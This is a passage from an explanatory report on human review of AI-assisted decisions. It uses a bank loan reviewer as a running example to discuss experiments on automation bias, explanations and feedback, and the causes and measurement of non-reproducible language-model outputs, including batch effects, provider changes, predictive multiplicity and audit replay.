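In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations protect people from wrong advice. They asked 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients in 17 scenarios. The clinicians decided alone in five scenarios and saw a recommendation in the other 12. The researchers wrote these recommendations but presented them as coming from a machine-learning model. Eight were right and four were wrong.

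Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored the options for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Clinicians deciding alone averaged 0.357 out of a possible 1, which left them much room to improve with good advice.

The recommendations came with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the recommendation drew on the patient's diagnosis codes, which let the researchers separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. A feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. A heuristic-based explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

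| Explanation | Score with right recommendations | Score with wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendation was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When it was wrong, the clinicians scored lowest if they saw the list of features, which is the closest of the four to the feature attribution that the bank's reviewer would see. That score was significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone, but not significantly below the 0.298 they achieved with wrong advice and no explanation, so the experiment doesn't prove that the list made bad advice worse. Still, the bank has little reason to expect such a list to make bad advice harmless.

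Across all explanation types, wrong recommendations significantly lowered the clinicians' scores, to 0.299. Right ones raised them to 0.384, but this increase was not statistically significant. The clinicians averaged 0.356 across the 12 recommendations, almost the same as without help. They would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation.

Wrong advice misled the clinicians without making them noticeably less confident. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.67 when they decided alone and 3.62 after wrong advice, a difference that was not significant. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewer will feel unsure about the files he gets wrong.

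A more sceptical reviewer would not necessarily do better. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. But accuracy fell and confidence rose with familiarity, so these clinicians seem to have rejected good advice as well as bad.

### An explanation that shows discrimination

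The Joint Research Centre's experiment is the closest to the loan case. Professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one, even though the unfair system's explanation showed them exactly what was wrong with it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. Each professional chose between two applicants for a loan or a job, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

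One group decided without AI. Another received recommendations from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account, and a third received them from a "fair" system that did not. Both systems displayed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, which the researchers derived using LIME. In their example, the screen marks "male" with two plus signs and "female" with two minus signs. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

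Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not reduce the preference for Germans. The generic system shifted choices against both women and Italians, despite the warning and the visible minus signs.

Yet the professionals did not follow the systems closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in its summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

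The two findings are compatible. A weak influence that always pushes in the same direction can change the overall result without making any single reviewer look obedient. An override rate of around 45% would normally suggest that reviewers were using their own judgement, but managers could not have learned from it that women were being disadvantaged.

Both groups with AI saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped or harmed. It supports the narrower conclusion that telling reviewers a system counts gender against an applicant does not ensure that they will cancel out the effect. The bank's reviewer could likewise fail to correct for the applicant's postcode, even if the screen showed that it had raised her estimate.

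People followed biased advice more readily in a hiring experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), where 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of particular races. The participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious prejudice. The test made people think about their own bias and did not give them a better explanation of the system.

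### What the averages leave out

These results might reflect the particular tasks that researchers chose. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 on tasks that included making decisions and creating content. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

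People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Given how much research had gone into explanations, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that the field might emphasize them less.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the same experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also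 better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer needs to be good at assessing loans before he can make good use of an explanation.

These averages combine right and wrong outputs, so they cannot rule out the pattern in the opening illustration, in which explanations increase acceptance of both. There is some evidence for that pattern. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, in studies where people and AI were about equally accurate, explanations appeared to increase reliance on both right and wrong predictions. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

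Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another reason why explanations seemed useless on average. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants in most of the studies had no chance to learn. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. The antidepressant experiment limited learning even further by presenting each recommendation as the work of a different model, so that clinicians would not form a general view of the system's accuracy.

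| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Performance against the better of human or AI alone (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The loss without feedback is clear, but the gain with feedback is less certain because its interval includes zero and it depends on only 24 results. In conditions without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how far to rely on the AI. This is plausible, since someone who repeatedly sees the AI make mistakes on files with a certain kind of explanation can begin to distrust that kind. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that affected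 the results.

The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained of this lack of feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers access to data on their performance and potential biases.

Loan reviewers get slow and incomplete feedback on their decisions. A reviewer may learn only years later that he approved a bad loan, when the borrower defaults. He rarely learns that he refused a good one, because the bank usually never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank could give him feedback on both kinds of mistake within minutes by planting errors in some files, at least for errors it knows how to plant.

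### Judging the case before seeing the answer

If the AI's answer influences people before they have studied the evidence, one remedy is to withhold the answer until they have made up their own minds. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case before they can accept advice on it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this remedy in a randomised trial with an AI system that got steadily worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026).

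The trial had 48 participants, whom Schlicker and colleagues call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but set its answers by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

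Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half heard the recording first, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

In the first block, participants in the two groups were right 81% of the time on average. They would have scored 90% by always copying the AI, so they must have rejected some correct advice. By the last block, in which the AI was always wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. There were only two possible answers, so they agreed with the AI's wrong answer in the other 42% of cases.

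The recordings had not become harder, since participants who judged first were about as accurate in their initial answers at the end as at the beginning. In the last three blocks, final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than these unaided initial answers. Oversight therefore corrected some of the AI's errors, but the patients would have been better off without the AI.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Over the whole trial, the two groups performed about equally well. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, those who judged first were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. Switching to the AI's answer in that block always meant replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

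Most participants did not notice that the system was failing, even after ten wrong answers in a row. After the trial, six of the 48 (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable, including eight of the 24 who had judged first and ten of the 24 who had not.

The confidence ratings may explain this result. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, although those answers remained as accurate as before. Trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Because they believed the system was 96% accurate, participants may have assumed that they were wrong when they disagreed with it. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

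Earlier work had been more encouraging. As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, techniques such as making people wait before seeing an explanation reduced overreliance on wrong predictions. However, the techniques also reduced reliance on correct predictions, and people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Schlicker and colleagues predicted that judging first would help, based partly on that experiment and partly on 2025 work by de Jong and colleagues on partial explanations.

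Differences in design may explain the conflict. Making someone wait for an explanation differs from asking for a full judgement and then revealing a contrary verdict from a system with an impressive record. The heart-sound participants also received a verdict without reasons, so they had nothing to examine when they disagreed with it. The trial was small, its blocks always came in the same order, and it is unclear how much the mismatched pictures contributed to the result in the last block. The trial still shows that judging first is not a dependable safeguard, though not that it never works.

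In the trial, people abandoned sound judgements once they saw the AI's answer. The bank can still benefit from the technique if it sends every case where the reviewer's first judgement and the AI disagree to a second reviewer, who sees both answers without being told which is the AI's. This would cost more, and no experiment described here has tested it, but it would stop the first reviewer from deferring to the AI unnoticed.

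### When an explanation is worth checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than an inability to resist a machine's advice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unexamined, and tends to pick the option that offers the most benefit for the least effort. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it sufficiently lowers the effort of checking relative to the other options.

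In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, participants who saw explanations overrelied on the AI as much as those who saw only its answer, consistent with earlier research. When the mazes were harder, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced it further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last study, participants also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for difficult mazes.

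Many of the earlier explanations failed partly because they saved people little work. In one experiment, people answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the ingredients, but they still had to estimate the calories in each and add them up.

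A simple inequality captures the reviewer's choice. He has reason to check a recommendation if

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would expose the error, *L* what a wrong decision would cost him, and *c* the cost of checking. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, that a check exposes half of the errors, and that a wrong decision costs the reviewer an hour of extra work on a complaint. The left side is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes. He won't spend ten minutes studying the whole file. An explanation that cuts the check to eight minutes changes nothing, but one that cuts it to one minute makes checking worthwhile.

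This calculation includes the harm to the applicant only if the bank makes that harm matter to the reviewer, for example by assessing him on the errors he catches instead of the number of files he closes. He also has less reason to check the recommendations of a better AI system. If only 1% of them are wrong, the left side falls to 18 seconds, and even the one-minute check is no longer worth his time.

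People don't make this calculation consciously, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that trust and personal satisfaction matter too. Their account fits the heart-sound trial less well. Participants who judged first had already done the work when they gave up their own answers, so saving effort cannot have been their only motive.

Explanations can achieve less for loans than for mazes. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit, but the outcome of a loan with a 23% risk of default isn't known on the day of the decision. The reviewer can easily check whether the system used the right facts, for example by comparing the income in the explanation with a linked payslip. If the explanation shows that the postcode raised the estimate, he can also see that the system used a factor it perhaps shouldn't have, though the Joint Research Centre's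 results suggest that seeing this may not be enough.

The reviewer can't tell from the same screen whether the system gave two missed payments too much weight, because he would need data on many past borrowers to judge that. A perfectly faithful explanation would show him the weight the system used, but he still couldn't tell that it was excessive. A bank that tests its explanations only for faithfulness therefore doesn't know whether they help its reviewers catch errors.

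### From the laboratory to present systems

Most of these experiments used simulated AI so that researchers could control when errors occurred. The errors were also far more common than a bank would accept. The advice was wrong in 12 of the 40 cases the radiologists read after their training set, in four of 12 for the psychiatrists and in half of all cases for the heart-sound participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, regards the mammography experiment as strong evidence of how the radiologists responded but warns against applying its figures directly to practice.

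Reviewers at work could do better or worse. They can ask colleagues, request documents and return to a file the next day. A radiologist can consult earlier scans, and a physician can examine the patient. Professionals may also take more care when a mistake would harm a real person. But Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder. Rare errors could also be harder to catch, because reviewers get little practice at spotting them and detecting a malfunction takes sustained vigilance, especially when the system has previously worked flawlessly.

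The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to June 2023, so it provides little evidence about language models that write out long reasoning. Age may matter less for the heart-sound and mammography results, which depend on how people react to a one-word verdict or a category from a system they believe to be good. A more capable model would not obviously change that reaction. But if the model outperforms the reviewer, the meta-analysis suggests that the reviewer's changes will on average make the decisions less accurate than the model's own, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as the letter from the applicant's new employer.

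Language models also change what an explanation looks like. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a plausible concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the output deserves and so makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it identified did not test this directly. A page of polished reasoning takes longer to verify than a bar chart, but a model that quotes the relevant line of the payslip beside each claim could make verification much quicker, as long as the reviewer still looks for what the model left out.

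A bank doesn't have to guess which effect is stronger among its own staff. It can plant known errors in the review queue, show explanations for a random half of them and compare how many the reviewers catch. The main obstacle is the number of files. Suppose that reviewers catch 40% of planted errors without explanations and the bank wants to know whether explanations raise this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a standard formula gives

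7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

planted errors in each half. The true number would be somewhat higher, because one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other. No single reviewer could work through so many in a reasonable time, but 40 reviewers with 20 planted errors each would provide 800. The bank would also have to follow the correct recommendations in the same queue, to make sure that the reviewers had not caught more errors simply by rejecting more of everything.

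## Can the same AI output be produced again?

Many checks on the bank's system involve running it again. To see whether the postcode mattered, a specialist changes it and compares the two results. An auditor reruns last year's file to see whether the bank's record is right. Neither can conclude much if the same file can give different results.

A points table doesn't have this problem, because anyone can add up the same points and get the same total. The bank's original neural network comes close. It might return 23.00001% one day and 22.99999% the next, which would matter only to an applicant almost exactly at the 15% limit. Language models are much harder to repeat. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, describe what determines an output with a formula that, without one term specific to their own method, reads

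y = F(x, s; M, D; B)

Here *y* is the output, *x* the input text and *s* the seed for any random choices. *M* is the model's code and parameters, and *D* is the deployment, meaning the serving software and the graphics processors (GPUs) it runs on. *B* is the state of the batch, which includes the other requests the server is handling at the same time. A bank that uses a model through an API controls *x*, sometimes *s*, and usually nothing else.

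### Random sampling

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the *temperature*. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next word has a 60% probability of being "refuse" and a 40% probability of being "approve". Two identical requests would then get different words 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "refuse" rises to 69%. At zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

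A provider can therefore remove this cause by setting the temperature to zero, or by fixing the seed so that every run makes the same draws, but customers often can't. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, each a model accessed through a specific route, such as the developer's API or a cloud platform. Two used a temperature of zero when it was requested, eight rejected it, and four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

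### Why other customers' requests matter

Even at a temperature of zero, an answer can change because of rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models usually calculate with far fewer digits. In *bfloat16*, a common 16-bit format, 1.00012 rounds to exactly 1. Coarser rounding makes the order of additions matter more. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 0.003 to 1 twice would give 1.00, because each sum would round back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.006, and adding that to 1 would give 1.01.

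This doesn't yet explain why the order would change between two runs. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputed a common explanation and argued that it doesn't apply when a language model answers a request. The explanation is that a GPU's cores finish at unpredictable times and the software adds up their results as they arrive. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results.

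It attributes the variation to the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together. The number of requests affects how the server divides up the work. With many requests, each core can calculate a whole sum by itself, but with few, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy and then add up the parts. The numbers are the same, but they are grouped differently and so rounded differently. No data from other customers' files enters the applicant's, but her file may produce slightly different numbers at noon, when the server is busy, than at midnight.

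These differences are tiny, and most have no visible effect. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, where the same model answered the same question twice. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Because each token depends on those before it, the two answers diverged from that word on.

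Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed. In a loan file, if "but" and "and" were almost equally likely to follow "she has recently changed jobs", the same fact could be assessed in two different ways.

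Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12, even though the software always chose the most probable token. This variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point even with 16-bit arithmetic, so the average score can change little while many individual answers change.

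### Changes to the model and its sources

Providers also change their systems without changing the model's name. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unannounced changes to commercial APIs alter outputs over time. Some providers return a "fingerprint" of their system with each answer, which can show that the system has changed but doesn't give users access to the old version.

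Suzuki may have caught such a change. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on two consecutive days, and its verdict on each document was the same across all five runs within a day. For one or two documents, however, the verdict changed between the two days, although the model's identifier did not. Suzuki tested from the outside and does not claim to know the cause. A bank that validated the model in a single afternoon would have missed the change and recorded the model as stable.

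Sometimes the provider announces the change but the customer's software doesn't detect it. In release notes dated 8 October 2026, which Suzuki cites, Google retires one Gemini model and automatically redirects requests for it to a newer one. Old models can also become unavailable at short notice. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), an experiment on AI-written code, lost one planned model because the host withdrew it before the run, and had to replace another because its developer released a successor on the day of the run.

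The input may also differ. The bank's software might search the lending policy for relevant passages, read scanned payslips and request the applicant's debts from a credit agency, then combine everything into the text that the model receives. If the bank has revised its policy, or the applicant has since paid off a card, the model receives different text in a rerun. The search and the text recognition can also produce different results from the same sources. When Suzuki rebuilt a search index from identical data in a widely used search engine, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. Text recognition on a busy server produced different text for 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages.

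Retraining replaces the model. Training usually starts with random parameters and processes the data in random order, so a second run on the same loan records can produce a different model, even if its accuracy stays the same.

### How often repeated runs differ

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026) reports 4,104 experiments with eight models at a temperature of zero and with fixed seeds. Models behind commercial APIs reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally. According to Suzuki, the API figure is an average for the two models tested on every task, based only on exact character-for-character matches.

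Character-by-character comparison is a very strict standard. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which concerns financial work, also uses a measure that counts two outputs as different if they cite different sources or contain different numbers, such as $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million. The applicant would hardly mind if a rerun reworded her refusal, but she would mind if it approved the loan, and an auditor would mind if it refused her for a different reason.

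Suzuki measured these things separately, on work that resembles legal assessment. Each model read public documents about a blood glucose meter and judged whether they satisfied a sentence from US regulatory guidance. It had to choose a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent each of the 70 requests five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. The table gives single-day results for some of these deployments, and for an open-weight model that Suzuki ran in a mode designed to give repeatable results.

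| Model and route | Requests with a changed label (of 70) | Requests with changed evidence (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's API | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's API | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's API | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's API | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, own server | 0 | 0 |

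In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the other three. The table shows that evidence can change while the label stays the same, and that the route can matter as much as the model. It can't be used to rank the models, because the deployments ran under different settings. Suzuki works for a company that sells the repeatable system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

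A zero in the table is also weaker evidence of reproducibility than it looks. If a model gives a different answer with probability *q* on each run, it gives the usual answer *n* times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Five identical runs can happen even if *q* is 40%, and they rule out only values above 45% at the 95% confidence level. To rule out values above 5%, the bank would need 59 identical runs of the same file.

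In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) asked GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from British MPs to the prime minister into 21 policy topics. With a temperature of zero and nothing changed between runs, two runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of the questions. Over five runs, 65 questions (5.42%) changed topic at least once. GPT-4o is an old model, but the much newer ones in Suzuki's test varied too. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services. A guide from the UK's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the AI Act requires testing for consistent performance. However, the provisions Yorke cites don't specify how to measure agreement between runs.

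In medicine, how consistently a model repeats its answers depends on the task. *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* (Sufi and Mahmoud, 2026) summarises 34 papers. In one, GPT-5 determined the stage of patients' cancers from 552 scan reports, and its repeated answers agreed almost perfectly. In another, models extracting data from medical studies were less consistent between sessions on outcomes, which are harder to extract, than on background facts. A review of 31 studies on AI advice for cancer treatment found that consistency varied substantially and that many of the studies didn't fully report their settings. Without those settings, nobody can tell whether inconsistent answers came from an unstable model or from sampling at a high temperature.

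### Making the batch irrelevant

Thinking Machines Lab also showed how to remove the batch effect. A GPU performs each operation with a small program called a *kernel*. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. A kernel can do this by splitting sums into pieces of a fixed size. For example, it might always cut 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

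A repeatable system makes other checks much easier. To test whether the postcode affects an applicant's recommendation, the bank needs to run the file only once with each postcode. If the recommendation changes, the postcode must be the cause, because nothing else could have altered the result.

This method is slower because the server gives up shortcuts that suit the current batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that is handling ten ordinary requests when it receives an eleventh that needs a repeatable answer. The whole batch then has to use the slower kernels, and the server's output falls by 56%. A provider with thousands of customers has little reason to slow them all down for one bank.

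Later work has reduced the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape so that the server can keep most of its fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary when the serving software switches between kernels according to the load. With standard settings, a change in load alone altered 33 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems. Their method fixes the choice of kernels in advance.

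| Work | Reported cost of repeatable answers |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 42 to 55 seconds for 1,000 requests, instead of 26 |
| Suzuki | 18% more time |
| *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
| Xin and colleagues | 4% to 17% more time per token |

These tests used different models, machines and loads, and most of the researchers measured their own systems, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Xin and colleagues report that the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Still, a lender that needs a few thousand recommendations a day could probably accept an 18% delay. The greater obstacle is that the lender can apply these methods only to a model that it, or a willing provider, runs on known machines.

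The guarantee also ends when the hardware changes. Suzuki repeated 776 assessments on a different type of GPU with the same software, and 34 labels changed. A second machine with that type of GPU matched the first exactly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to get identical results on different types of GPU by restricting the arithmetic to operations that follow a common standard.

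Regulators may not require any of this. The draft Annex 22 for medicines manufacturing would allow only deterministic models in critical uses, but according to Suzuki, its drafting group has since discussed allowing generative models depending on the risk.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if a system returns the same output every time, the applicant's result can depend on which model the provider happened to choose. This is because of *predictive multiplicity*, where competing models with similar accuracy make conflicting predictions about individual cases. Yorke takes the idea from earlier work by Marx and colleagues.

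To measure it, researchers compare a baseline model with all the alternatives whose error rate is higher by at most a small amount ε. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases in which at least one alternative disagrees with the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases in which any single alternative disagrees with it. The bank can use ambiguity to see how many applicants could have received another answer, and discrepancy to see how many answers could change if it switched models once.

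Yorke's experiment measured both ambiguity and discrepancy. It compared eight reasonable set-ups of GPT-4o, which differed, for instance, in whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy, judged against topics assigned by people, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and no difference between them was statistically significant. The ambiguity was 24.3%, the share of questions that received different topics from different set-ups. The discrepancy was 11.6%, the largest share of questions on which any single set-up disagreed with Yorke's default. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, and the set-ups all used one model, whereas Marx and colleagues compared separate classifiers.

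The rate of disagreement for loans would differ, but it can't exceed the two models' error rates added together, because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The disagreements probably won't be spread evenly across applicants. An applicant with a high income and no debts will get the same answer from nearly any sensible model, while one close to the cutoff may be refused because of the random numbers used to start training.

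The applicant can't discover this from her explanation, even if it describes the chosen model perfectly. The software company could, by training several equally accurate models and marking the files on which they disagree, and the bank could then send those files to its reviewer. But the models may also be wrong about files on which they agree. In Yorke's results, all eight set-ups agreed on a topic for 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one.

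### What a replay needs

To replay the recommendation on the applicant's loan, someone must store everything that could have affected it. Suzuki's definition of a system's configuration covers most of this. The table describes the case in which the bank uses the software company's product, which sends requests to a language model on another company's servers.

| What to store | Who usually holds it |
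|---|---|
| The application and attached documents, exactly as the system received them | Bank |
| Text read from scans, with the version of the reading software | Software company |
| Policy passages retrieved, with the search settings | Software company |
| The credit agency's reply on that day | Bank or software company |
| The complete input text, including the product's standing instructions | Software company |
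| The model's parameters and exact version | Model's developer |
| Temperature, seed and other sampling settings | Software company, as far as the developer lets it set them |
| Serving software, its settings, and the type of GPU and drivers | Company that runs the servers |
| The full output, and the rule that turned it into a recommendation | Bank and software company |

The list is shorter for the original credit network: her data, the model file, the software version and the 15% limit. The model file may be small enough for the software company to deposit a copy with the bank or an independent custodian.

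A replay also has to use the stored replies. If it queried the credit agency again, it would get today's debts, so the software has to intercept the request and supply the answer from the day of the decision. Storing a *hash* of each intermediate result also helps. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. If a replay fails, the auditor can compare the hashes in order and find the first step that differed, such as the reading of a payslip.

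The model and the machines are the hardest entries in the table to preserve. A commercial developer won't normally hand over its model's parameters and may retire the version within months, whereas Suzuki notes that manufacturers must keep documents on medical devices for at least ten years. Even if an organisation runs its own model, its GPUs may not last. Without the model or the machines, only the stored output remains, and it can't show that the recorded model and data would produce it again. Some organisations may not have logged even the output.

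If the same version of the model is still available but doesn't give repeatable answers, the bank can run the file many times and report how often it gives each answer. Refusal in 97 of 100 runs and refusal in 55 of 100 are both useful findings, and the second would be a good reason to decide the case again.

### Agents with many steps

Replay becomes harder when the system is an *agent*, which carries out a task in many steps and chooses each step in light of the last. A lending agent might request a credit report, notice a gap in the payslips, search for the employer and then recalculate the applicant's income. Suppose that each of 20 steps repeats with a probability of 0.99 as long as everything before it has repeated. The probability that all of them do is

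0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one run in five would therefore differ from the original in at least one step. If each step had a 0.95 probability of repeating, only 36% of runs would repeat in full. For 99% of runs to repeat in full, each step would need a probability of about 0.9995.

A different path may still lead to the same recommendation, so these figures describe the agent's steps and not necessarily its conclusion. They matter to an auditor who wants to know why the agent never looked at the letter from the applicant's employer. Some steps also can't be safely repeated. If the agent emailed the employer, a replay must use the recorded reply instead of sending the email again.

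### What the reviewer's approval changes

None of these causes depends on the reviewer. By the time he confirms the refusal, the system has drawn its random numbers, the server has grouped the requests, and the software has retrieved its documents. His approval doesn't fix the random seed or preserve the model. Whether the final outcome is repeatable also depends on how consistent he and his colleagues are.

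He also sees only one of the outputs the system might have produced. The person checking Claude Opus 5.5's assessment of the glucose meter could have received any of three labels, each with its own reason and quotations, and nothing on the screen would have shown the other two. Since suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists and physicians in the experiments on wrong advice, chance variation in the output could affect the reviewer's decision. Showing him the results of several runs would at least let him see when the system's output varies.

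The set-up can determine whether a human reviewer sees a case. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, sending an output to a human reviewer if the model's score for it was below 0.99. The share of outputs sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Part of this range may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, because in set-ups where the model wrote out its reasoning first, the score could come from a point before the final answer. But a bank that copied such a rule from one set-up to another could lose nearly all of its human review even though its policy stayed the same.

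People may mistake exact repetition for confirmation that a decision was correct. Suppose the software company's product records self-employed applicants as unemployed. The system will refuse the same people every time, the hashes will match, and an auditor's replay will reproduce each wrong refusal. Somebody has to compare the system's data with the applicants' own documents to find the mistake.

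## Does human review make final decisions more consistent?

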